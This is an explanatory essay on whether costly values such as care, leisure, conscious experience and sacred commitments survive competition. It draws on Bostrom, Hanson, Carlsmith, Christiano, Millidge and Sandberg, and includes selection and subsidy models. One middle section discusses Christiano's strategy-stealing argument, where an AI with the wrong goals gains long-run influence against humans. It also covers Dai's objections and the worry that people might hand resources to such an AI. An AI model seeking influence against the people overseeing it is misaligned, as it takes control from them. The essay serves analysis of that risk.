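# Values That Cost Their Holders in Competition: Whether Care, Leisure, Conscious Experience and Sacred Commitments Can Survive

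## The question and its terms

Two imaginary farming communities have the same land, skills and number of people, and differ only in how they use a tenth of their income. The first spends it on people who can never repay it, such as the incurably ill or the orphans of strangers, while the second spends it on more land and better tools. If nothing else intervenes, the second community will be richer after a generation, and after several it may own most of the valley, even if nobody has attacked the first community or argued it out of its generosity.

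Whether such values can last is a question for biology, economics and history as much as for moral philosophy, and some writers have asked it about the whole future of intelligent life. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argued that competition might keep producing ever more complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating everything people care about. He presented this as a possibility to take seriously, not a forecast.

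A sacrifice is not always a competitive disadvantage. How far the generous community falls behind depends on whether the tenth it gives away comes from investment or consumption. Suppose both communities would otherwise consume 80 of every 100 units they earn and invest 20. If the givers take the ten units from investment, they invest half as much as their neighbours and quickly fall behind. If they take the ten units from consumption, by eating plainer food and wearing older coats, they still invest as much as their neighbours. They live less comfortably but don't fall behind, unless the plainer life also harms their health, leaves them with fewer children or drives members away.

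### How competition selects among values

The *fitness* of a value is how fast the people, groups or machines holding it grow in number or resources, compared with those that do not hold it. A *fitness cost* is how much holding the value slows that growth. Neither term implies praise. Bostrom remarks that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but the outcome would still not be good.

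Growth can come by several routes, and a value may do well on one and badly on another. The most obvious route is having children. Bostrom says that the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, averaged nine children per woman, and he attributes the sect's expansion to this. A second route is conversion, the only one open to the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters choose not to have children. A third is wealth, which accumulates for those who reinvest it, whether or not they have heirs. Copying would be faster than any of these. If people could one day run as software, as "uploads" reconstructed from detailed brain scans, a new copy would need no childhood, and Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads could double in days or less.

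Selection can also spread a way of life that few people would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the rise of agriculture as an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same amount of land. Their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone farmed. Assadi presents this reading of the archaeology only as plausible. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

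### Four goods that look costly

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed things that people fear intense competition would erode, including consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He compared them to holidays in a very demanding job, which an employer grants only as far as the work requires. Most of the worry concerns four kinds of good.

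Care for beings who cannot return it uses food, money and time that the carer does not get back. Care between trading partners does not raise this puzzle, because each can return the favour. Leisure lets a rival gain by working through the same hours. Rich conscious experience would be a handicap if some unconscious process could do the same work with less energy or fewer parts, but nobody has established that one could. Aesthetic and sacred commitments use labour on things that produce no income, and they rule out some profitable options. A *sacred value* is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods. For example, a people who will not mine a holy mountain leave its ore for others to take.

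### How a costly value can last

*Slack* means conditions in which competition is too weak or too slow to remove a trait that puts its holders at a disadvantage. Scott Alexander's essay *Studies On Slack* explains the idea with an imaginary planet of eyeless animals. An eye requires three parts, which are useless until all three are present, and each part forces the animal to eat 1% more. Under perfect competition, the first animal with one part always dies. It has a chance of surviving if a disaster has emptied the land, if food suddenly becomes plentiful, or if the animals live in small isolated valleys where luck matters more than a 1% handicap.

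Modern societies may owe much to slack. Assadi observes that many practices that look competitively disadvantageous are widespread today, but gives reasons to doubt that this will last. Income per head is far above subsistence, but it cannot rise forever on fixed resources, and population growth could then bring it down. Technology also now changes too fast for the practices best suited to any one stage to take over, but that protection would end if progress slowed. A strong advantage of defence over attack would make slack last longer, since a community that nobody can conquer can ignore its neighbours' growth.

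A *subsidy* is a continuing transfer of resources that offsets a fitness disadvantage. The provider of the subsidy takes on the disadvantage. If a rich city sends the generous farmers enough each year to make up for their tenth, the city grows a little more slowly than it could, and a second city that sends nothing gains on it. The first city now has the same problem the farmers had. Bostrom concludes from this regress that only a *singleton*, his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could indefinitely favour values that put their holders at a disadvantage, because it has no outside rival to fall behind.

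*Enforced protection* means rules, backed by power, that keep competitors out or forbid the more competitive behaviour. Examples include a reserve closed to settlers and a law against making children work through the night. No money has to change hands, though someone must pay for the policing. The protection lasts only as long as the power behind it.

None of this would be necessary if the value had a hidden benefit that made up for its visible disadvantage. The generous farmers might attract recruits, or trust one another enough to do without locks and lawyers. Their charity might also work as a *costly signal*, a display that others believe because it would be too expensive to fake. The standard biological example is the peacock's tail, which a peahen can rely on as a sign of fitness because only a fit bird can support one. A merchant might read a community's gifts to strangers in the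 same way and extend it credit.

A hidden advantage can also come too late to save the trait that provides it. *Studies On Slack* describes a second imaginary planet, where a solar flare kills every unshielded animal once in an eon and shielding requires 1% more food. Between flares, the unshielded animals breed faster, until the only shielded ones left are a few new mutants in each generation. Then the flare kills nearly everything. The species needs shielding in the long run, but shielded animals are outcompeted in almost every generation. Showing that care or leisure eventually benefits a society therefore does not show that competition will preserve it.

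The remaining possibility is that a value survives in a niche where its competitive disadvantage does not matter, though it is then safe only while few people hold it. *Niche partitioning* is the coexistence of competitors because they depend on different resources, places or times. If the generous farmers live by grazing an upland too poor to plough, the growth of the grain farmers below does them little harm. *Negative frequency dependence* means that a trait does better the rarer it is, so competition does not drive it out. One monastery in a province might live comfortably on pilgrims' gifts that could not support fifty.

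### What makes a cost irreducible

Almost any value can survive if someone supports it enough, and among thieves almost any value beyond self-defence is a liability. Whether care or leisure disadvantages its holders too much to last therefore depends on the rules they compete under. Bostrom objects to describing social intervention as help for the unfit because laws, institutions and other people's attitudes partly determine who counts as fit.

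An *irreducible cost* is a fitness cost that remains under the best available institutions, not counting continuing transfers or bans on competitors. The definition excludes these because unlimited transfers and bans could remove any cost. It still allows secure property, enforceable contracts, audits that let an honest firm prove its honesty, and agreements that every party wants.

Suppose twenty shopkeepers would all like to close on Sundays, but each opens because the others do. Any one of them who closed alone would lose customers. An agreement to close, with a fine for breaking it, removes that cost, so all twenty sign. Then a newcomer who has no wish to rest opens a shop. The agreement offers him nothing, and a law making him close would protect the others by force. The cost of resting is therefore reducible among the twenty but irreducible against the newcomer, unless resting gives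 them some hidden advantage. Carlsmith makes this distinction with larger examples. Two states in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so coordination can in principle help them, but it cannot help against a rival who likes building weapons.

A change of rules can also turn a ruinous trait into a winning one. A heart cell gives up the chance to multiply freely, and among free-living cells it would soon vanish. *Studies On Slack* explains that all the cells in a body carry the same genes and the immune system attacks those that divide out of turn, and that bodies with such rules outcompete bodies without them. Protection can also be temporary. The essay recounts, while inviting experts to correct it, that Japan put high tariffs on foreign cars after the Second World War, and that firms such as Toyota used the respite to develop more efficient methods than the American ones. If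 that history is right, the carmakers' disadvantage was real but could be reduced. A practice that survives under protection may not always need it.

Most of these costs would be reducible if agents with good values could copy any competitor's methods and differ only in how they use what they win. This claim is the general form of *strategy-stealing*. If it is correct, the generous farmers could invest their tenth now, match their neighbours acre for acre, and give from a larger fortune later. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), stated a narrower version. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) assumes for the sake of argument that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that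 gains about as much.

That plan suits a *deferrable good*, one that its holders can postpone until competition is over without losing it. A civilisation might postpone building concert halls, but it cannot postpone feeding people who will be dead by then. Mining a holy mountain during the competition also breaks the commitment to it, even if the mining later stops. The plan has a further problem if some rivals have what Carlsmith calls *locust-like values*, which favour growth and resource consumption for their own sake. Such rivals could gain speed by burning resources that others would want to save for later, and anyone who copied them to keep up would destroy the resources they were competing for.

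### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which competitors can outdo the holders of a value that puts them at a disadvantage. In the first, the holders lose their resources and die out, as a species does when another displaces it. In the second, they survive, perhaps without declining in number, but their share of the population and its wealth steadily falls.

Compound growth shows how far apart the two can be. Two holdings start equal, but one grows at 2% a year and the other at 3%.

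| Years elapsed | Slower holding, as a multiple of its start | Faster holding, as a multiple of its start | Slower holding's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 7.2 | 19 | 27% |
| 200 | 52 | 369 | 12% |
| 300 | 380 | 7,100 | 5% |

After 300 years the slower holding has grown about 380-fold and yet amounts to about 5% of the whole.

Someone who cares only about the amount, such as how many orphans have a home or how much music people play, may find nothing here to regret. For them, 380 times as much is a great success, whatever the neighbour gains. Bostrom comes close to this view when he proposes that policy should maximise the total resources of those who keep consciousness and enjoyment, or at least stop that total from falling to zero. He would accept property-owning robots without feelings if their work increased the total.

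Others care about the share, partly because power tends to follow relative size. Someone who owns 95 percent of the world's wealth can outbid, outvote or rob the owner of the rest, and Bostrom questions whether the slower growers could protect their property in the long run. The share also matters because resources are limited. Bostrom notes that even expanding through space in every direction at the speed of light would add resources only as a power of the time elapsed, while an unchecked population grows exponentially. Whatever the faster growers claim first is lost to every other use, and he counts that loss as a disaster even if nobody dies out.

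Once the total stops growing, each side's share determines how much it has. If property is secure, the slower side's share in the example would stay at about 5%. If property is not secure and the faster side keeps gaining at the same relative rate, the ratio of the slower side's holding to the faster side's would halve roughly every 71 years, and the slower side's shrinking share would eventually lead to extinction.

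## Arguments about which goods competition would remove

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom disputes what he calls the Panglossian view, which holds that because evolution has led from microbes to minds, language and rising living standards, it will presumably go on producing things worth having. One weakness of this view is that observers can only see a history in which life survived. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, the only observers would live on the remaining planets, and they would all see the same encouraging history. Even a dependable trend can end, and most of the paper is about how evolution might stop producing things worth having.

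### The outsourcers and the drudges

One of his two scenarios concerns what he calls mindless outsourcers. People have become uploads, and engineers have learned to split a mind into modules that each do one job. An upload that used to do its own accounts now rents time on an arithmetic module, then on a language module, and eventually on a module that reads its goals and makes its decisions for it. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so competition favours standard parts. Some uploads might choose to go on doing their own thinking, but they would be less efficient and would lose ground.

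By the end, the economy might contain nothing that amounts to a person. Bostrom compares what would be left to corporations and states, which are complex and powerful but, most people believe, feel nothing. Such a world could be very rich but have nobody to benefit. He doesn't claim that minds will split into separate modules this way. A mathematics module might work well only with the language module it was fitted to, so the best unit might stay about the size of a human mind. But human-type minds may be the best design only within the limits of human neurons, and uploads would not have those limits.

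The other scenario, all work and no fun, keeps consciousness but removes most of what people enjoy about it. The workers spend every hour on dull, intense labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. People like jokes, games, art and parenting because liking them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but nothing guarantees that it will help in the future.

Bostrom argues that people live comfortably today partly because human tastes have not caught up with modern conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate as much sperm as he could, but hardly anyone does. Average income rises only while output grows faster than population, and output has grown faster partly because people want few children and a newborn takes about fifteen years to mature. An upload could copy itself at once. If nobody limited copying, the number of uploads would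 rise until income fell close to the cost of staying alive, and a state that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. An upload that wanted an hour of play would then have to pay for that hour's computing out of wages that barely covered its working hours.

### Why display may not rescue play and art

Dancing and poetry might survive as costly signals, like the peacock's tail. Bostrom thinks this possible but gives several reasons for doubt. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without mates. There may also be more efficient ways to prove one's worth. A professional lender today relies more on bank statements and ownership certificates than on a borrower's Rolex. Future auditors might inspect a mind directly and certify what they find. A good certificate would be as hard to fake as a costly display, and an honest applicant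 would need far fewer resources to get one.

The displays that survived might also have no value of their own. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, rival chiefs competed by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth, which was also a costly signal.

The point about auditors is the most damaging of these because it does not depend on uploads or how they reproduce, though it applies only to qualities an auditor can check. An employer can test whether a musician has quick fingers without paying for a concert, but people who want to hear the concert still have to pay for one.

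### Taxes, subsidies and a power without rivals

If agents without these goods would win by default, Bostrom thinks society could either prevent such agents from arising or change the rules so that they no longer win. He thinks prevention can only supplement changes to the rules. Error-correcting codes could keep copies exact, but an upload can also change by learning, adding new abilities or combining modules in ways nobody predicted. Preventing all such changes would mean keeping society static. Some people alive today would also willingly copy themselves many times and give up leisure if it helped them multiply.

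One possible rule is a ban on outsourcing, which would be simple but wasteful because some tasks are best done that way. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise whole minds. Suppose outsourcing saves 30 units on one task and 5 on another. A tax of 10 units per task would leave the first task outsourced and return the second to a whole mind, and the revenue would help support that mind.

Bostrom gives three reasons why the tax might be needed even though people who value play can spend their own money on it. First, their property may not be secure, because richer and less playful agents could take it by force or by getting laws passed in their own favour. Second, tastes drift. Some descendants of people who love music will not care for it, so the number of music lovers will shrink over the generations unless enough other people come to love it. Third, many people may want conscious,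 playful beings to exist in the distant future, but each may leave it to the others to pay.

In his view, only a singleton could sustain such a tax, because any lesser power would fall behind rivals that did without it. A state that foresaw being overtaken might cut its subsidies in advance, and the good things they supported would then shrink before any rival had beaten it. He allows that a singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code that includes means of enforcing itself, as well as a world dictatorship. A singleton might also emerge from a general war, if agents could bind themselves permanently to an alliance and some of those with good values bargained their way onto the winning side, though he considers this a wasteful and dangerous detour.

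The economist Robin Hanson (2003) reached the same condition from a less hopeful starting point, arguing in a mailing-list post that nobody takes over evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe. Assadi argues that strong agreements among several powers, or a strong enough defensive advantage, could in principle stop the pressure without a single ruler. Bostrom warns that a singleton might become a permanent, global oppressive regime, and he leaves open what anyone should promote now.

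### Expand first, enjoy later

Bostrom refers readers to Hanson's (1998) model of the race to settle space, from *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In the model, "seeds" travel to "oases" of resources around stars, grow into colonies and launch new seeds towards more distant stars. If nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, only colonists whose strategy gives the highest sustainable average speed will stay near the leading edge. Hanson argues that this selection effect lets us predict how frontier colonists will behave from weak assumptions about their technology. *The Great Filter* describes the losers as those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate, and lingering would include stopping at a pleasant star to enjoy it.

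One reply accepts that civilisations compete to expand, but disputes how much valuing happy lives would slow them down. Suppose two civilisations set out at about the same time through otherwise empty space. The expanders want only to spread, while the settlers want to fill their stars with people leading happy and interesting lives. The settlers can put off creating those lives. They can send out self-replicating probes at nearly the highest possible speed, programmed to start creating them only after reaching the most distant galaxies they can.

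The handicap is then the extra weight of storing the orders. A probe already needs an artificial mind able to run the expedition, along with star maps and a technical library, so the orders might add one part in a billion to its stored data. Data storage is itself a small part of the probe, which also carries fuel, shielding and factories. If the orders slow the probe by one part in a trillion, the settlers fall about 0.01 light-years, or less than four light-days, behind while the expanders cover ten billion light-years. These ratios are guesses, but a lag that small would be negligible beside chance effects such as meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars.

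The reply depends on reachable space being finite. If the two civilisations started ten light-years apart, a penalty of one in a trillion would cancel that separation only after ten trillion light-years of travel. In the technical report *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) puts the farthest reachable distance at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years, because the expansion of the universe carries more distant galaxies out of range. The race would therefore end long before the penalty mattered. If reachable space were infinite, the faster side would eventually surround the slower one and take nearly everything beyond it.

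Finite space also limits how many solar systems anyone needs to dismantle to speed up the next launch. Dismantling a system makes most sense early on, when many unclaimed systems lie ahead. The settlers would dismantle some too, since they would gain more than they lost. As space filled up, the gain would shrink, and they would have no reason to dismantle the last systems they reached.

The orders must also stay intact during the journey. Computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, so they resist mutation far better than animals do. Sandberg adds that longer jumps help, because probes that travel between galaxies go through few generations, while the short hops of Hanson's colonists give selection many generations to act on. But Bostrom's doubt about learning still applies, since a machine intelligent enough to manage an expedition alone for a billion years may develop different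 goals from its builders, even if every copy is exact.

Once the settlers stop expanding, they have to be able to defend what they have. Sandberg assumes that they can, because a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could destroy its stores rather than surrender them, leaving an invader with a net loss. This threat would deter only an invader who came for the resources.

Patience may be the hardest requirement for human beings to meet. The settlers must begin with a large part of the frontier, compete as fiercely as everyone else for an immense time, and then stop. A builder can program a stopping rule into a probe more easily than a parent can teach one to a child, but someone has to want the rule before the launch. Whether anyone would want it depends partly on politics at home. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) argues that the mix of "personalities" on the frontier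 will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The settlers' plan is a case of strategy-stealing. The term comes from game theory, where one can prove that in certain games the second player has no winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead. Christiano illustrates his version with an AI that has the wrong goals and controls 1% of the world's resources, while humans control the other 99%. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, there are a hundred equal contestants. By symmetry, each can expect a hundredth of the future, so the humans together can expect 99%. He credits the argument to Jessica Taylor.

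The argument depends on the groups being as good at this as the AI. Christiano allowed that such an AI might care more about the distant future than many people do, but he thought this might give it a one-time advantage without changing how the competition works afterwards. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objected that a one-time loss could still be a large share of what is at stake.

Dai also saw a conflict in the idea of an AI assistant that competes on its owner's behalf. An assistant that defers to what the owner wants today will also respect the owner's mistakes, and it may miss a subtle strategy that the owner cannot understand. Christiano said he had in mind broad instructions, such as to keep the owner in control while gaining influence that the owner could later use for any purpose. He conceded a different danger, that people might hand their resources to an AI with the wrong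 goals because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

Dai separated the claim that humans can match an AI's influence over the future from the claim that this influence will get them most of what they want. People often conflate the two, but the second does not follow from the first if some of what humans want will be gone by the time they can use their influence.

### Where copying fails

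For the sake of argument, Carlsmith grants the optimist that AI systems do what their owners intend, so human values can compete even though human labour cannot. He gives the example of parents who hire a guard to protect the children they love. The guard supplies the labour, and the parents direct it towards what they value. A machine could replace the guard without making the children less safe. Any disadvantage that human values still have must then come from their content.

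Races that leave every side worse off don't count as a disadvantage of this kind, because a binding agreement can end them. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements, since better technology may make promises easier to verify and enforce. A locust-like rival would not sign one. He imagines locusts burning a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even an AI that wanted only paper clips would not burn the galaxy, since it would want to turn the matter into paper clips.

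The settlers' plan meets part of this challenge. The settlers too would burn a system wherever they gained more than they lost by it, so the locusts' advantage comes only from fuel that nobody else would think worth burning. How much speed that fuel adds depends on engineering at the edge of physical limits, and Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on it.

Other handicaps arise even against ordinary rivals. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal has fewer options than one willing to do all three. Winning can also require the harm one hoped to prevent, as it would if the most competitive economy ran on exploitation or tyranny. Carlsmith warns against taking comfort from the success of liberal societies, because about a century of history covers few of the political systems that could exist.

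Dependants are another kind of weakness. A civilisation that cares about frail biological humans has to protect them, which takes resources that a rival without dependants can spend on itself. The rival can also threaten the humans to extract concessions, and the civilisation can't make a similar threat in return.

Reflection also takes time. Agents that never ask whether their methods cause suffering, or do not mind whether their successors share their values, save the effort of finding out. One commenter on the talk suggested that a race to launch probes could disadvantage anyone who wanted to think first. Sandberg's arithmetic is mildly reassuring. Over a journey of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, increasing speed by one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. A civilisation could therefore spend its years of reflection improving its probes and lose nothing,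 until the probes were as fast as they could be. After that, each further year of thought would delay arrival by a year.

He also reports that if two groups can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send probes of the same mass to the same targets slightly faster and arrive first everywhere. People whose values make them even slightly poorer before the launch could then lose far more than that small difference in resources. The effect fades only when both sides' probes have reached the highest practical speed.

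Carlsmith admits that his case against strategy-stealing is "a little cheat-sy", because he can search all possible values for one that beats his own. Real rivals may have scruples or dependants too, and competition may never produce a true locust. He also doesn't think that competitors form a simple ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Still, he expects a gradual pull towards valuing power for its own sake, because an agent that enjoys acquiring power needs no other reason to do it.

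The damage locusts could do depends heavily on whether defence is easier than attack in space. Carlsmith says that people often tell him they are confident it is, and that their confidence surprises him. The same commenter put the probability that defence is easier at perhaps 80%, and concluded that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20% of the value of the future in expectation. The 80% is one person's guess, and the 20% estimate assumes that locusts do little harm where defence is strong. But a strong defence protects only the stars that someone already holds, and locusts could still reach the empty ones first. Sandberg's reason for expecting holdings to be safe, that owners can threaten to burn their own stars, is also weakest against locusts, because the threat would not deter them if they would like to see the stars burned. The commenter also named vacuum decay as an exception.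 This hypothetical physical process might let someone with few resources destroy everything, and no border defence would stop it.

### The dangers of controlling competition

When neither agreement nor copying helps, people usually propose preventing the rival from arising or growing too strong. This could involve banning the creation of agents with locust-like values, or limiting reproduction, technical progress and military power. Carlsmith finds this frightening and wants his audience to as well. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

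People who favour controls on competition tend to imagine an ideal version and may get something else. Carlsmith lists totalitarian rule, incompetence, and a monopolist's habit of crushing newcomers. Ending competition might also end learning and exploration. The controls might not even work, since selection goes on at many levels at once and the controllers would have to watch for conflict and changing values in their own ranks. Even if they succeeded, they might meet an alien civilisation that had never restrained itself. Carlsmith thinks it most likely that no aliens are within reach, but accepts that a restrained civilisation would lose to such a rival or get caught in a wasteful arms race with it.

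He also asks how bad a world of unrestrained competition would be. Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent. If consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, which is an open question, their world would contain plenty of it. He is less hopeful about pleasure. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, but he doubts that usefulness would make anyone kind to the weak. On balance, he thinks the best futures require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned.

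### Competition as a source of good values

At a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued that human history is evidence against the pessimists. Fierce competition produced human beings, and it is hard to see how it could have produced creatures with values if it removes every value. Plankton also compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, all the others benefit from specialising against it.

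He then credits competition with producing particular values. In his account, affection and friendship help animals because friends help one another in trouble. Play and curiosity lead a learner to try things it would otherwise avoid, and so to find better methods. Even anger and envy are useful, since they move people to punish cheats and to resist anyone who is becoming too powerful. He thinks societies made kindness, honour and justice out of such drives when they needed large numbers of people to cooperate. He gives slack no credit for these values, and thinks it mostly lets traits drift.

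Millidge says that the process works only under certain conditions. The parties must have roughly equal power and something to gain from one another. They must be able to communicate, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. Cheating must be possible, or nobody would need values that guard against it. Computation must also be limited. "Do not steal" is a rule of thumb for people who cannot work out in each case whether theft would benefit them, and an agent that could always do the calculation would not need it.

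An example shows how repeated dealing and equal power work together. Two traders can each deal honestly or cheat. If both are honest, each earns 3 a round. If one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the honest trader gets nothing. If both cheat, each earns 1. In a single round, cheating earns more whatever the other trader does. Suppose instead that they may meet again after each round, and that a trader who has been cheated never deals honestly with the cheat again. Cheating then earns 5 once and 1 in each later round, while honesty earns 3 every round. Honesty earns more on average whenever the chance of another round is above one half.

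If one trader cannot retaliate and has nowhere else to go, the stronger trader collects 5 in every round, and honesty never becomes the better policy, however many rounds follow. Millidge's explanation therefore does not cover care for the powerless. Coalitions offer some protection because, as he points out, many weak parties can band together against one that is stronger than any of them but not stronger than all of them. But a coalition admits only those who contribute something to it. One reader of the talk pointed to how humans have treated other animals and found nothing encouraging there.

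Other readers questioned whether the surviving behaviour would be what people value. A person can care about a friend for the friend's own sake, or act like a friend for the benefits. The second kind of person will betray the friend when the benefits stop. One critic argued that this takes no great intelligence, since people drop habits all the time once they stop being useful. The same critic thought a sufficiently strategic AI would not need curiosity either, because it could work out that exploring was useful and do it without any such drive. Another reader noted that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be dead. Bostrom had used the same comparison for his outsourcers twenty-one years earlier.

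Millidge accepted much of this. He replied that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but does not always, and that the cooperation he expects among AI systems might leave humans out. Some of his own predictions make his conditions less likely to hold. If machines can read one another's internal states, cheating may become impossible, and the values that arose to prevent it would lose their purpose. Display would likewise lose its purpose if Bostrom's auditors existed. Millidge's account is therefore better evidence about where human values came from than about whether they will last.

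### Applying the arguments to the four goods

The exchange suggests that a good puts its holders at little disadvantage if it can wait until the competition is over, because until then they need little more than orders to produce it later. A good is much harder to combine with competitive advantage if it cannot be deferred, forbids some of the methods that win, or has to be present in the workers themselves. These criteria indicate where to expect a disadvantage, but not how large it will be. For example, if looking after a fixed number of people takes 10 units a year, that is a tenth of an income of 100 but a thousandth of an income of 10,000.

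Beautiful things do well by this test. A civilisation can postpone making them, they do not restrict how it fights or trades, and the machines that quarry stone for a concert hall do not need a sense of beauty. The danger is that after so long without concert halls, nobody will want them when the competition ends.

Competition threatens leisure less for people who own machines than for people who live by selling their labour. Owners can rest without reducing their machines' output, and if they pay for their rest out of consumption, it does not slow their growth. Workers such as Bostrom's uploads have to take rest out of their own working hours, and a worker who postpones it for a lifetime never gets it.

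A civilisation that cares only about the total amount of conscious experience could also defer it, by sending unconscious probes with instructions to create conscious beings at the end of the journey. This would not satisfy anyone who wants the people doing the work in the meantime to have inner lives, or who wants the travellers to be the same people when they arrive. How much those preferences would put their holders at a disadvantage depends on whether a mind without consciousness can do the same work with no more resources, which none of these arguments can settle.

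Whether care for those who cannot repay it survives competition depends on who they are. Help for people not yet born can wait, unlike help for the living. Those who care also cannot grow rich by harming the people they care about, and a ruthless rival can threaten those people to gain leverage. Care has one advantage over conscious experience, because the worker who provides the help need not care. Carlsmith's guard can protect the children without loving them, as long as someone who does love them keeps control of the guard.

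Competition threatens sacred commitments most when they are prohibitions. A people can postpone building a temple but not obeying a prohibition, and a machine cannot perform a rite that only a believer can perform. How much they lose depends on what they prohibit. Refusing to mine a holy mountain gives their rivals very little advantage if it is one source of ore among hundreds, but if it holds the only deposit of a metal that everyone needs, they may lose the mountain as well.

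## Mathematical models of how a costly trait declines or persists

How long a people can keep refusing to mine their mountain depends on how much the refusal disadvantages them and on what offsets that disadvantage. Mathematical models can show how fast a given disadvantage would eliminate a value and what would stop the decline, but they cannot measure the disadvantage itself.

The simplest model has two types of individual, those who hold the costly trait and those who don't. For every descendant a non-holder leaves, a holder leaves (1 − s) on average, where s is the fitness cost per generation. Geneticists built the model for genes, but it applies to any trait passed from one generation to the next. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Morality and Altruism*, notes that the mathematics of evolving preferences does not specify whether people inherit them through biology or culture.

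### Steady decline

The odds of holding a trait are the number of holders divided by the number of non-holders. Each generation multiplies the odds by (1 − s):

odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 − s)^t

LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a chapter from a genetics textbook, gives a formula for how long a costly trait takes to decline. If the share of people who hold the trait falls from 90% to 10%, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 1 to 9, a factor of 81. With an illustrative cost of 1% per generation, this takes about 437 generations, or nearly 11,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. With a cost of 10%, it takes about 42 generations, or about 1,050 years.

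The log odds of holding a costly value fall at a constant rate, but the share of holders falls slowly at first and then much faster. In an example from lecture notes by Barton (2016), a type with a 1% advantage starts as one individual in 100,000. It takes more than 900 generations to reach a tenth of the population, but only about 440 more to reach nine tenths. A survey at any time in the first 900 generations would find the costlier type in more than nine tenths of the population. The long survival of a costly value is therefore weak evidence that it will last.

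A small advantage can transform a real population in a few thousand years. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* estimates the strength of selection from changes in a gene variant's share. Among the Toda of southern India, a variant that lets adults digest milk rose from an estimated 7.8% to 61% in about 125 generations. An advantage of about 2.3% per copy per generation would be enough to produce that rise, according to the formula.

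Selection acts more slowly on a trait when many individuals carry the gene for it without showing the trait. LibreTexts gives the example of silver foxes in eastern Canada, which hunters pursued because their pelts fetched three times the usual price. The gene for silver fur declined slowly because foxes with a single copy did not have the valuable coat. A value that people hold but rarely need to act on may last longer for a similar reason.

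### A supply of converts

Suppose that a fraction m of non-holders adopts the trait in each generation, regardless of how many others already hold it. If p is the share of the population that holds the trait and s is the holders' competitive disadvantage, conversion adds about m(1 − p) to p each generation and selection removes about s × p(1 − p). The two balance when p = m/s. For example, if s is 2% and m is 0.1%, the trait settles at 5% of the population. If m is greater than s, the trait spreads to everyone.

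The same formula gives the number of shielded animals on the planet with solar flares in *Studies On Slack*. Suppose a shielded animal needs 1% more food and therefore leaves 1% fewer offspring, and one newborn in a million gains shielding by mutation. About one animal in 10,000 will have a shield when the flare comes. A population of 100,000 would average about ten survivors, while a population of 5,000 would often have none.

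The formula works only if converts keep arriving when holders are few. People who discover a love of solitude for themselves meet this condition, but converts recruited by existing members do not, because fewer members recruit fewer people. If recruitment adds 1% to a community's numbers each generation and its way of life reduces them by 2%, the community still shrinks by about 1%. Such recruitment only slows the decline unless it at least offsets the loss, and people who leave the community add to that loss.

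### A subsidy and the level above it

A subsidy can keep the share of wealth owned by holders of a costly value steady, even if nobody else adopts the value. Suppose a society has 1,000 units of wealth. The holders own 100 units, which grow at 1% a year, and everyone else owns 900, which grow at 3%. Without a subsidy, the ratio of the holders' wealth to everyone else's would halve about every 35 years.

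The holders keep a tenth of the total wealth only if both sides grow at the same rate. If the others hand over 1.8 units in the first year, their wealth rises from 900 to 925.2 and the holders' from 100 to 102.8, so both grow by 2.8%. This levy is 0.2% of what the others own. In general the rate is s × p, where s is now the yearly gap in growth and p is the holders' share of the wealth. The levy is low here because the holders own only a tenth of the wealth. If they owned half, it would be 1% a year, or a third of the others' growth.

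The whole society now grows at 2.8% a year. A rival society in which nobody holds the costly value grows at 3%, so the first society's size relative to its rival halves about every 357 years. The subsidy preserves the value but permanently holds the society's growth below 3%. Without it, the holders would have dwindled and growth would have risen towards 3%.

A federation could then subsidise the society. If the society owned a tenth of the federation's wealth, the levy on the other members would be 0.02%, but the federation would grow 0.02 points more slowly than an outsider that paid nothing. Each further level of subsidy makes the disadvantage smaller without removing it, which is why Bostrom's argument ends with a singleton. A small enough disadvantage may not matter if the competition has a time limit. After a century, the subsidising society would still be 82% as large as a rival that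 had started at the same size.

The result reverses if the holders benefit their society enough in ways they cannot charge for. For example, if their presence raises everyone's growth by 0.3 percentage points, the subsidised society grows at 3.1% and overtakes its rival, although the holders would still fall behind their neighbours if the levy stopped.

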